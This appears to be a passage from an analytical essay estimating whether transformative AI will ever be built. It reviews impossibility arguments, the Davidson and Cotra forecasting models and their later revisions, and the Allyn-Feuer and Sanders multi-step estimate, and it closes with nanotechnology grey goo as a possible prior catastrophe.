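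Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university as Smith, objects that Smith and his co-author claim a mathematical impossibility without giving a mathematical proof. Their evidence concerns the types of model that people know about now, so the argument also has to assume that no other type could exist. Smith's own remarks suggest that the task is very difficult rather than impossible. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), he said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus, and added, "We are not holding our breath." But people did invent calculus, and the probability that transformative AI is ever built allows unlimited time for another revolution.

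Rapaport also asks why the model has to be so accurate. Human drivers have accidents, and a self-driving car that had fewer and milder ones would be useful even without a mathematical guarantee of safety. Human intelligence covers a range, and an AGI would only have to fall somewhere within it. A weather model's simulated atmosphere soon diverges from the real one, so it can't predict whether it will rain in a given town three months from now, but it still produces realistic storms. Similarly, a machine could think about as well as a person without predicting what any particular person will think next.

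The second step matters most for transformative AI, and it is the least convincing. Even if nobody can emulate a brain, someone might find another way to do a scientist's job, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. If the rest of the argument were sound, it would rule out a faithful copy of a human brain, but it would rule out transformative AI only if copying a brain were the only way to build it.

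### The intractability proof

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, do offer a mathematical proof. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so they accept that a program with human-like behaviour exists. What they claim to prove is that nobody could find it in a realistic amount of time by learning from data on human behaviour.

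They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any learning method, present or future, and has perfect data. She draws samples from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, each of which pairs a situation $s$ with something a human might do in it. She has to find a program $A$, no longer than some fixed limit, that satisfies

$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

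$B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, $B_s$ is the set of behaviours that a human might show in situation $s$, and $n$ measures how complex the situations are. If there are eight possible behaviours and two are human-like, a random choice is human-like 25% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program has to be human-like more often than that, by a margin $\epsilon(n)$ that may shrink as situations get more complex, but not too fast. She doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible.

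The proof shows that a fast solution to Dr. Ingenia's problem would also solve a second problem, which is intractable on standard assumptions. The second problem starts with a source of labelled data and a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, one could run it on the data several times and test the resulting programs on fresh samples. A program that beat guessing would show that the labels were predictable. Since no fast method can solve the second problem on those assumptions, none can solve Dr. Ingenia's either.

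van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built within "the next few decades or so" are astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They extend this to broad abilities such as language and perception, and argue that nobody could get round the problem by building a mind piece by piece. Present systems seem human-like, in their view, only because people don't test them rigorously enough.

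Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between the proof and this conclusion. The informal description takes $\mathcal{D}$ to be the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. Human behaviour has regularities that a learning method can exploit. For example, people who play chess mostly follow the rules. The proof shows that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, which computer scientists have known in broad terms since the 1980s, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the distributions on which they all fail.

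Guerzhoy shows how much the gap matters by replacing human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every step works as before, so the proof would imply that no machine could feasibly learn to classify the photographs, although neural networks did so in 2012. The same reasoning would imply that no machine could feasibly learn to tell dark images from bright ones, which is trivial.

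A similar gap exists in mathematics. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) discusses the argument that AI will struggle to discover proofs because proof discovery is provably hard. But the hardness result covers a problem with infinitely many instances, and any single instance may be manageable. One of the paper's case studies is the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that stayed open until an automated theorem prover settled it in 1996.

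One could try to repair the intractability proof by pointing out that people can carry out complicated algorithms, including ones designed to be unpredictable. For example, no learner could predict messages that somebody had encrypted with a secret random key. Guerzhoy replies that this failure isn't interesting, because nobody would expect a human-like AI to guess the key. He claims only that van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown AGI to be unlearnable, and doesn't claim to have shown that it is learnable.

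Children are another reason to doubt the broad conclusion, because they learn human-like behaviour in a few years from far less data than Dr. Ingenia has. Evolution has shaped their brains for the task, but this only shows that a suitable starting point makes the task manageable, and engineers may or may not find one.

Even a sound version of the proof wouldn't rule out transformative AI. It would show that learning from human data can't feasibly reproduce human behaviour across the full range of situations, but transformative AI doesn't have to behave like a person. For example, a system that finds better batteries can check its designs against experiments, whether or not a human chemist would have proposed them.

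### What the systems of 2026 add

Language models now hold fluent conversations and write working software. They learned to do so largely from examples rather than hand-written rules, so machine learning can clearly produce some broad and useful skills. This is a problem for Landgrebe and Smith in particular because, according to Rapaport, they treat mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and they thought adequate training material for it couldn't exist. They can still deny that fluent conversation amounts to mastery, but to support that they now need a test that people pass and language models fail.

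These systems don't show that transformative AI is possible. So far they have changed the world less than the Industrial Revolution did, and their success at tasks with many examples to learn from is weak evidence that they could succeed at tasks with few.

Transformative AI could be possible even if language models never reach human level, however large they become. Chalmers listed four routes to AI: emulating a brain, artificial evolution, writing the program directly, and machine learning. He doubted only direct programming, and language models are just one kind of machine learning. If they fail to reach human level, transformative AI will probably arrive later than their developers hope, but the other routes remain. A critic of language models can consistently give transformative AI a 10% chance of being built by 2040 and a 99% chance of being possible.

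### How much doubt is left

An objection lowers the first factor only to the extent that it rules out every kind of transformative AI. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that people could never build a machine capable of human-level thought, whether for one of the reasons above or because the task is too hard. If that is the case, she thinks there is a 15% chance that the obstacle also rules out narrower kinds of transformative AI. Her probability that transformative AI is impossible is then 0.20 × 0.15, or 3%.

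These inputs are only illustrative, but they show that someone can take the objections seriously and still end up with a small number. A 3% chance of impossibility caps the lifetime probability at 97%:

$$P(\text{ever built}) = 0.97 \times P(\text{not permanently prevented first} \mid \text{possible}) \le 0.97$$

If the same reader puts the lifetime probability at 80%, the second factor must be about 82%. These figures imply a 17% chance that people could build transformative AI but something permanently prevents it. If she doubted only that it was possible, she would have to give a 20% chance that every kind of transformative AI is impossible.

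## How forecasting models turn time into probability

Someone who is nearly sure that transformative AI is possible still has to estimate how likely it is to arrive by a given date. Two researchers at Open Philanthropy built models to do this. Tom Davidson's gives AGI about a 20% chance by 2100, while Ajeya Cotra's gives transformative AI about 78%. Both models allow for arrival after 2100, so the remaining 80% and 22% are not the probabilities that such AI will never exist.

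### Davidson's semi-informative priors

A prior is the probability someone holds before looking at a particular body of evidence. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and has since heard only how much effort researchers were putting in and that they hadn't yet built AGI. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, and asked what probability of AGI would be reasonable for this person.

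Davidson started with a rule that Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Applied to AI, the rule treats each year of research as a trial that either produces AGI or fails, with the same unknown chance of success every time. If every chance from 0% to 100% seems equally plausible at the outset, then after $n$ failures in a row the chance of success on the next trial is $1/(n+2)$. Davidson counted 64 failures through 2020, so the chance of AGI was 1 in 66 for 2021 and about 20% by the end of 2036.

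Davidson thinks this is too high. In 1956, before any failures had been observed, the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. The answer also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. With two-year trials, the ten-year figure falls to 83%, and with one-month trials it rises to 99%.

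He corrected the rule by choosing the starting chance, which he calls the first-trial probability, from experience with comparable projects. Another input controls how quickly failures lower the chance. At the value he prefers, a first-trial probability of $1/N$ becomes $1/(N+n)$ after $n$ failures, and the chance of success within the next $m$ years is

$$P(\text{AGI within } m \text{ years}) = \frac{m}{N+n+m-1}$$

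Laplace's rule is the special case where $N$ is 2. Davidson's central value for $N$ is 300. With 64 failures, that gives a probability of 16/379, or 4%, by 2036 and 80/443, or 18%, by 2100.

The result depends mostly on the 300, and the evidence for it is thin. To choose it, Davidson, in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, compared AGI with four kinds of development:

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** Such fields often succeed within decades, which suggests at least a 7% chance of AGI by 2100.
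- **Technologies that transformed work and society.** He counts only two in 10,000 years, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, but assumes they are more likely when technology in general is advancing fast. This suggests at most about a one-in-three chance by 2100.
- **Other exciting technologies now in development.** If all of them had a high chance of success, there would soon be far more breakthroughs than in recent decades. This also suggests at most about one in three.
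- **Famous mathematical conjectures.** The rate at which mathematicians settle them suggests 25%.

He gave most weight to the first comparison and least to the last, and described all the arguments as fairly weak.

The model so far counts every year equally, but AI research has been growing unusually fast. In Davidson's preferred source, the number of AI researchers was rising by 11% a year, against about 4% in a typical field, and the computing power they used was rising faster still. Defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in research effort, instead of a year, raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. Defining it as a fixed percentage increase in computing raises the chance to 15%. Davidson then averaged several versions of the model and gave 10% of the initial weight to AGI being impossible. His final estimates were 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5%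 to 35%).

Under this model, decades of failure are weaker evidence against AGI than people often argue. In the calendar-year version, 64 failures lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Davidson concluded that failure so far can't justify putting the probability of AGI by 2036 below about 5%. Anyone who gives a much lower probability must have expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, or must be relying on evidence that the model leaves out.

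His figure for 2100 also looks much less pessimistic once the calculation continues past that year. In the calendar-year version, the chance of AGI reaches 50% after another 363 years and 90% after roughly 3,300. If AGI is possible and people keep trying for long enough, they are certain to succeed.

Adding the 10% weight on impossibility changes this only a little. The 64 years of failure raise that weight from 10% to about 12%, because failure is more likely if AGI is impossible. Under this version, AGI has a 16% chance by 2100 and an 88% chance of ever being built. The 88% figure assumes that research continues for thousands of years, and a forecaster who doubts that should give a lower one.

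Davidson meant his numbers as a starting point. His model excludes evidence about what AI systems can do, even the fact that they were clearly some way from AGI in 2021. When he added the assumption that nobody would build AGI by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%. Progress since 2021 is a reason to go higher, but the model can't take it into account.

### Cotra's biological anchors

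Cotra's model, released as a draft in 2020, relies on the kind of evidence that Davidson's excludes. She asked when a developer could afford enough computing power to train a "transformative model", a single AI model that would amount to transformative AI if many copies were at work. She warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her specific numbers were "very much in flux".

She estimated how much computing such a model needs by comparing it with the human brain. She explained the central estimate of the brain's processing power, about $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations a second, in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021). It assumes that each connection between neurons fires about once a second and does the work of one to ten operations. Engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than evolution's, so she supposed that a transformative model built in 2020 would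 have needed to be about ten times as large as the brain.

Training a model takes far more computing than running it, and it is unclear what the equivalent of training was for the human brain. Cotra therefore used six different answers, the "biological anchors" of the title. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives the typical requirement and the weight for each:

| Anchor | Computing needed to train a transformative model | Operations | Weight |
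|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Enough for a brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Genome | Enough for a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As for the short horizon, but feedback takes up to 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
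| Neural network, long horizon | As for the short horizon, but feedback takes up to 32 years | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
| Evolution | As much as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| None of these | Much more than any anchor suggests | – | 10% |

The "horizon" is the amount of experience, measured in human time, needed to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that learns to run a company might have to wait years. Cotra considered the length of the horizon the largest source of uncertainty. Her estimates of the computing needed span about 22 orders of magnitude.

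The other half of the model projects what the largest training run could achieve in each year from 2025 to 2100. Three trends make a given result more affordable, and Cotra put a limit on each:

- better algorithms halve the computing needed every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors
- the price of computing halves about every 2.5 years, and levels off after falling a millionfold
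- spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy

For each year, the model adds up the probabilities of all the requirements that a developer could afford to meet by then. The total is about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

These limits explain why the curve rises steeply until mid-century and then flattens. A millionfold fall in price takes about twenty halvings, or fifty years. Spending that doubles every two years grows a thousandfold in twenty years, so it soon reaches 1% of GDP and can then grow only as fast as the economy. Even if every anchor became affordable, the curve could not exceed about 90%, because Cotra gave a 10% chance to all of them being far too low. The other 12 percentage points missing in 2100 are the probability that the true requirement is one still too expensive by then, such as repeating the whole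 of evolution.

The missing 22% therefore reflects the cost of one method of building transformative AI, using the algorithms of 2020 as a baseline. It includes no estimate of the chance that people stop trying, and it doesn't show that other methods would fail. Cotra wrote, in a passage Hadshar quotes, that the model probably understates the chance of transformative AI in the long run, for example by 2075, because researchers would probably have found "an entirely different path" by then. She also expected the price of computing to fall below the limit she had set, perhaps through optical chips.

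She thought the model overstated the chance in the first few years of the forecast, since developers might have enough computing power but lack the data, or have to wait for safety testing or regulators. She was willing to use its output as a rough forecast for dates 10 to 50 years ahead, which excludes 2100. Epoch AI points out that the model ignores outside events that could delay development, so its estimate could be too high. Judged on its method alone, the 78% estimate is too low, but disasters and bans could reduce it.

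The figure for 2100 also depends heavily on the projected trends. When the Forecasting Research Institute kept Cotra's anchors but used the XPT superforecasters' estimates for prices, spending and algorithms, the result fell from 78% to about 60%. The superforecasters didn't endorse this result, and Hadshar notes that by 2023 newer data had already shown some of their inputs to be inaccurate.

### What came after the two models

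In 2022 Cotra moved her median year for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. In 2023 Davidson updated Cotra's model to allow for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Both dates now look late to many forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, traces most of the error to a single input.

The retrospective draws on John Crox's comparison of the inputs to Davidson's 2023 model with data since 2020. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Their forecasts of spending and prices were close, but they expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and the actual improvement was about 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, where the easy gains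 were already gone, and had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other. With the corrected numbers, Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030.

Forecasters now also use a more direct measure, how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that AI can complete. The research organisation METR tracks this for software work. In LEAP, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 a model will succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person eight hours. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecasting group AI Futures has guessed that AI will start to improve itself in earnest once it can handle tasks that take a person a few weeks to a few months.

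All these revisions concern the date. A forecast that follows a trend until it crosses a threshold gives the year of the crossing, and anyone who thinks the trend might stop first has to estimate that chance separately. Faster growth in effective computing makes more of Cotra's anchors affordable by 2100, so it should raise her 78%. But it doesn't change the 10% she set aside or help determine what happens if all the anchors are wrong.

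### Yearly rates

A simpler method needs no theory of how AI works. If the yearly rate is constant at $r$, the chance that an event happens within $T$ years is

$$P(\text{by } T) = 1 - e^{-rT}$$

For small rates, $r$ is almost the same as the chance of success in a single year.

If a model assumes a constant annual chance of arrival above zero, transformative AI is certain to arrive eventually, however low that chance is. At 0.1% a year, it would have a 7% chance of arriving in the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, but a chance of more than 99.99% over ten thousand years.

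The formula also works backwards, turning a forecast into the rate it implies. The Forecasting Research Institute published enough figures from LEAP to do this. Since the experts' chances for 2039, 2050 and 2065 assume that AGI arrives before 2100, the first step is to multiply them by the panel's 80%:

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Unconditional chance | Implied yearly rate since the previous date |
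|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 1.7% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 2.6% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 2.7% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% | 2.0% |

The first rate is measured from 2026. The others are calculated from the probability that AGI still hasn't arrived by each date. For instance, that probability falls from 40% in 2065 to 20% in 2100, and halving over 35 years is a decline of about 2.0% a year. The same method puts the unconditional chance of AGI at 50% by about 2057.

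These rates are rough, and the drop from 2.7% to 2.0% after 2065 could easily come from rounding rather than from the experts expecting progress to slow. If the panel's figure for 2100 had been 85%, the last rate would have been 2.5%, and at 75% it would have been 1.6%. The superforecasters' rates are about 2.4% a year until 2047, their median year, and 2.1% after that.

A more serious problem is that these medians come from separate questions, and there may be no panelist who would accept all of them. Suppose a panel has three members:

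- Ana gives AGI a 95% chance before 2100, with a median year of 2040 if it arrives.
- Ben gives it 80%, with a median year of 2080.
- Carla gives it 30%, with a median year of 2050.

The panel's median probability is 80%, from Ben, and its median year is 2050, from Carla. Combining them gives a 40% chance by 2050, which is half of 80%. But Carla's own chance by 2050 is 15%, Ana's is at least 47.5%, and Ben's must be below 40%, because he doesn't reach 40% until 2080. If Ben's is 20%, the panel's true median for 2050 is 20%, half the converted figure. LEAP's real answers are probably less scattered, but measuring the error in its converted figures would require the individual responses.

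### After the deadline

If the rate stayed at 2% after 2100, the remaining 20% chance that AGI had not arrived would halve every 35 years. The chance that it had arrived would be 90% by 2135 and 95% by 2170, and would keep rising towards 100%.

A real chance of "never" remains only if the yearly rate falls fast enough. In Davidson's model it falls so slowly that success is still certain eventually if AGI is possible. Suppose instead that the 2% rate halved every 35 years after 2100. The future rates would then add up to about 1, and the remaining 20% would never shrink below a fraction $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of its size. That leaves about a 7% chance that AGI is never built and a 93% chance that it is.

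There is a good reason to expect a falling rate even if the difficulty of the problem never changes. A forecaster doesn't know whether AGI is merely hard or actually impossible, and every year without success makes "impossible" more likely. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the world is one where AGI is impossible. In the other 90% of cases AGI is hard, with a constant yearly rate after 2065. To match the LEAP figures for 2065 and 2100, this rate has to be about 3.1%, because the "hard" cases without AGI must shrink from 30% to 10% over those 35 years while the "impossible" ones stay at 10%. Her forecasts then compare with those of someone who is sure AGI is possible as follows:

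| By | Sure that AGI is possible | 10% chance that AGI is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 2065 | 60% | 60% |
| 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| 2135 | 90% | 87% |
| 2170 | 95% | 89% |
| Ever | 100% | 90% |

If AGI had not been built by 2100, she would think it equally likely that AGI is hard and that it is impossible. If it still had not been built by 2170, she would be 90% sure that it is impossible. Her overall yearly probability of AGI would fall from about 1.6% in 2100 to 0.3% in 2170, even though her yearly probability assuming AGI is hard would stay the same.

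Worlds where something has permanently stopped research have the same effect as worlds where transformative AI is impossible, except that their share can grow for as long as the danger of such a stop lasts.

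## Why multiplying many steps gives very low numbers

Another way to estimate the probability of transformative AI by a given year is to list everything that has to happen by then, give each step a probability, and multiply the probabilities. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) does this with ten steps and gets 0.4%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were writing for an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges gave AGI a probability of roughly 10% to 45% by 2043. The contest defined AGI as, roughly, AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at about human cost or less. Their essay took this to mean systems already in large-scale use by 2043 for at most $25 an hour, including any robot bodies, so a superhuman AI that cost thousands of dollars an hour wouldn't count.

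### The ten steps

Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps succeed.

| Step | Probability | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | AI still struggled with driving and radiology, which are much easier than AGI |
| AGI learns faster than people do | 40% | People need 20 to 30 years of experience to master skilled work |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | Matching a brain would have cost at least $250,000 an hour in 2023 |
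| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | The world might need 40 million a year |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% | Chip factories and power stations take years to build |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | Governments would worry about jobs and national security |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | An early AGI might advise people to slow down |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | China might invade Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips |
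| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | AI could make engineered pandemics more likely |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | A severe one might come every 200 years or so |

The first five steps multiply to about 1.1%, and the five possible derailments reduce that to 0.4%:

$$\underbrace{0.60 \times 0.40 \times 0.16 \times 0.60 \times 0.46}_{\approx\,0.011} \times \underbrace{0.70 \times 0.90 \times 0.70 \times 0.90 \times 0.95}_{\approx\,0.38} \approx 0.004$$

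Most of the pessimism is about technology, because the estimate would still be only 1.1% with no wars, pandemics, depressions or regulation. The cost step lowers the estimate most. Even if the other four technical steps were certain, the total would be no higher than 6%.

### Where the 16% comes from

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, like Cotra, started from how much computation the brain does, but they think her figure of $10^{15}$ operations a second is about 100,000 times too low, for two reasons. First, researchers had needed a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons to reproduce the signals of one real neuron, which suggests multiplying by 1,000. Second, Cotra counted only the moments when a neuron fires, about once a second. A neuron can fire about 100 times a second, and they argue that it also computes when it could fire but doesn't, which suggests multiplying by another 100. They estimate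 that the brain does $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ operations a second.

In 2023 a leading AI chip performed about $10^{15}$ useful operations a second and cost around $2.50 an hour to run. Even at the lower end of their estimate, matching a brain would have taken 100,000 chips and cost $250,000 an hour. They concluded that the cost had to fall about 100,000-fold to get below $25 an hour and leave money for training and robots.

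They expected better chips to cut costs by a factor of 10 to 100, and energy use was one obstacle to a larger saving. If each AGI needed $10^{21}$ operations a second, running 100 million of them on 2023 hardware would use about as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The rest of the saving had to come from an AGI that needs far less computing than a brain. This is possible, since an AI that answers phones in a call centre doesn't need a sense of smell or an athlete's reflexes. But early designs are often inefficient, so an AGI could also need more computing than a brain.

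They considered ten levels, from $10^{16}$ operations a second or less up to $10^{25}$ or more, and gave each a 10% chance because they didn't know which was more likely. Combining these chances with their forecast for chips produces the 16%. About ten of the 16 percentage points come from the lowest level, and another five from the next one up.

The final probability therefore depends heavily on where the range is centred. If Cotra's brain estimate is right and the range is just as wide, the probability of the cost step rises from 16% to about 65%, and the final probability rises from 0.4% to 1.6%.

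Existing neural networks are a reason to doubt the higher brain estimate. On some tests, they recognise images about as well as people do, with a tiny fraction of the computing that this estimate implies for the visual parts of the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could reply that such systems are brittle. They cite the founder of a radiology company, who says that a radiologist can learn to recognise a rare condition from a single example and that nobody knows how to build a model that can. This is a fair point about reliability, but it doesn't show that reliability takes 100,000 times more computing.

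### The multiple-stage objection

Some critics distrust the whole method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, named its flaw the "multiple-stage fallacy". The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, because Trump had to get through six stages and had at best a 50% chance at each. By the following March Trump had passed four of them. By Silver's numbers, he had at most a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%. Each success was evidence that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed, so the later probabilities should have been higher.

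The blogger jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis in full. It has three parts:

- People don't properly imagine a world in which the earlier steps have succeeded, so their later probabilities are too low.
- They leave out other routes to the same result.
- They prefer middling probabilities, so adding steps can push the total as low as anyone likes.

Small differences in confidence add up quickly over ten steps:

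| Probability of each step | Probability of all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 58% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 98% | 82% |

A forecaster who believes each step is 98% likely but says 90% to avoid sounding overconfident cuts the final probability by more than half. The 58% row shows the probability each step would need, if all were equal, to give Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's result.

The same trick can make an event look too likely, as the title of the Effective Altruism Forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests. Someone who lists ten independent routes to AGI and gives each a 10% chance calculates a 65% chance that at least one works, even if each route deserved only 1%.

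*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims that multiplying the probabilities of stages gives systematically low answers, though its author is only 75% confident in the post's claims. Yudkowsky had called jefftk's estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) "ridiculous", but jefftk defends the method. Businesses routinely use it to predict how many people will complete each stage of becoming a customer, and jefftk says they do much better with it than without. But a business can check its estimates against past customers, and nobody has comparable data on AGI.

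Multiplying many steps may give a low number because the method is biased, or because the event really does need many things to go right. Sempere's *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* suggests giving some probability to each explanation. Sempere was writing about Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI, which Nate Soares had criticised as biased in this way. The suggestion seems reasonable for AGI by 2043 too, because cheap AGI that does most of the world's work requires algorithms, chips and electricity.

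### Does the objection apply here?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection. They concede that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but deny making either of the first two mistakes. They say they chose steps general enough to cover many kinds of AGI, and estimated each step's probability assuming the world was already on course for AGI. In that world, they expect companies to build chip factories and power stations much faster than today, but they also expect higher risks of regulation, war and engineered pandemics. This assumption therefore raised some of their probabilities and lowered others.

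Even so, the chip step doesn't seem to take full account of success at the cost step. By their own figures, if running costs fall below $25 an hour, there is about a 94% chance that each AGI needs no more than about $10^{17}$ operations a second. At that level, and with the better chips they assume, running enough AGIs to do a tenth of the world's work would take about 3 million wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. Yet in the chip step they give equal probability to seven levels of wafer demand, from under 100,000 to over a billion.

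The highest levels come from training, which could take far more computing than running the finished system. But an AGI that takes little computing to run would probably also take less to train. Ruling out the three highest levels for this reason would raise the probability of the chip step from 46% to 79%. Using Cotra's brain estimate as well would raise the final probability to about 2.8%, seven times the published figure.

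The steps also leave out some routes to transformative AI. Karnofsky's AI scientist could transform the world from a few data centres, without robots and without enough chips to replace a large part of the workforce. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers who think robots are unnecessary to set the probability of that step to 100%, but they still assume deployment on a huge scale because their reading of the contest's definition requires it. Their 0.4% is therefore not an estimate of the probability of transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense.

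The steps also leave out events that might speed AI up, such as a government crash programme during a war. Even a small omission matters when the listed steps give only 0.4%. An overlooked route with a 2% chance of success would raise the total to about 2.4%.

### What has changed by 2026

The evidence since 2023 bears most on the algorithms and cost steps. If algorithms kept getting about three times as efficient each year, the rate in Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, they would improve 100,000-fold in just over ten years, the whole saving Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were looking for. However, that rate mainly measures the cost of training a model to a given standard, not of running it, and the easiest gains may come first.

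The fast-learning step is harder to judge. Language models learn many skills at once from recorded examples, without decades of practice. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that recordings would be enough for jobs where the right action depends on the result of the last one. A chef who adjusts a recipe after every soufflé can't learn faster by baking a hundred at once. Language models' success at writing software doesn't settle that doubt, because a program is quick and cheap to test. It is also little evidence of whether companies can make tens of millions of good robots.

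The chances of avoiding disaster have hardly changed. If the danger is the same every year, three years without a derailing war raise the chance of avoiding one from 70% to only about 74%, and the chances of avoiding a derailing pandemic or depression rise by about a percentage point each.

Suppose a reader gives the algorithms step 85% and the fast-learning step 70%, accepts the higher figures for cost (65%) and chips (79%) and the small changes for disasters, and keeps the other estimates. Her probability of AGI by 2043 is then about 7%, or 12% if she thinks robots are unnecessary. These inputs are illustrative, but none is extreme. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought even 3% unlikely, which now looks overconfident. Still, 12% is low enough that the method remains a useful check on the view that AGI by 2043 is almost guaranteed.

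### What happens without the deadline

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think AGI is possible and likely, and that transformative AGI is "rather likely by 2100". Both views are consistent with their estimate of 0.4% by 2043, because several of their steps are hard only if they have to be finished within twenty years.

The fast-learning step is the clearest example. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that if researchers have the right algorithms and hardware by 2043, but each AGI has to learn its job at human speed, the world would have to wait until about 2073 for artificial chemists and lawyers. That would delay transformative AI without lowering the probability that it is ever built.

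Hardware advances also become more likely with more time. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list six major improvements to transistors that took about 12 to 40 years to go from prototype to mass production. They give less than a 1% chance that a replacement for the silicon transistor will arrive on a global scale by 2043, but say they are very open-minded about longer periods.

Their derailment figures also measure the chance of delay. They put the chance of a severe conflict by 2042 at 40%, and the chance that such a conflict would delay transformative AGI past that year at 75%, which gives the 30% war risk in the table. Most of this risk comes from an invasion of Taiwan, but companies could eventually make the chips elsewhere. Sempere likewise expects that unforeseen events would mostly delay AGI.

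With unlimited time, the fast-learning step is unnecessary, and four technical steps remain (algorithms, cost, robots and chips). If each has a 95% chance of eventually succeeding, given that the ones before it do, the chance that all four succeed is 81%. At 98% each, it is 92%. These figures leave out the possibility that something permanently prevents transformative AI from being built.

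## Nanotechnology, war and pandemics: disasters that could come first

If transformative AI is possible but nobody ever builds it, something must have permanently prevented it. Disasters are the most obvious candidates, and for years the leading one involved nanotechnology. Around 2000, some of the people who had thought hardest about advanced AI expected molecular manufacturing to arrive first and perhaps kill everyone who might have built the AI.

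### Molecular manufacturing and its two dangers

Nanotechnology is any work with structures measured in billionths of a metre, and most of it couldn't cause a global disaster. *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk* (Phoenix and Treder, 2008) makes an exception for molecular manufacturing, in which machines called assemblers would build objects by guiding individual molecules into place. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes a general assembler as a device that can make a wide range of atomically precise structures from a detailed design, chemicals and energy.

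A machine that can build almost anything might be able to build copies of itself. The engineer Eric Drexler, who popularised molecular manufacturing in *Engines of Creation* (1986), warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes the passage. Most people call this scenario "grey goo", though Freitas and Merkle think "global ecophagy" is more accurate.

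The machines would need only days because their number would keep doubling. Suppose the first one weighs about as much as a bacterium, $10^{-15}$ kg, and the number of machines doubles every hour. All the living things on Earth weigh very roughly $10^{15}$ kg. To match that, the machines would have to multiply $10^{30}$-fold, which takes 100 doublings, or just over four days. Real bacteria can double even faster, but their growth is limited because they run out of food, get eaten and can't easily reach everything. Drexler feared that designed machines would be hardier and could live on almost anything.

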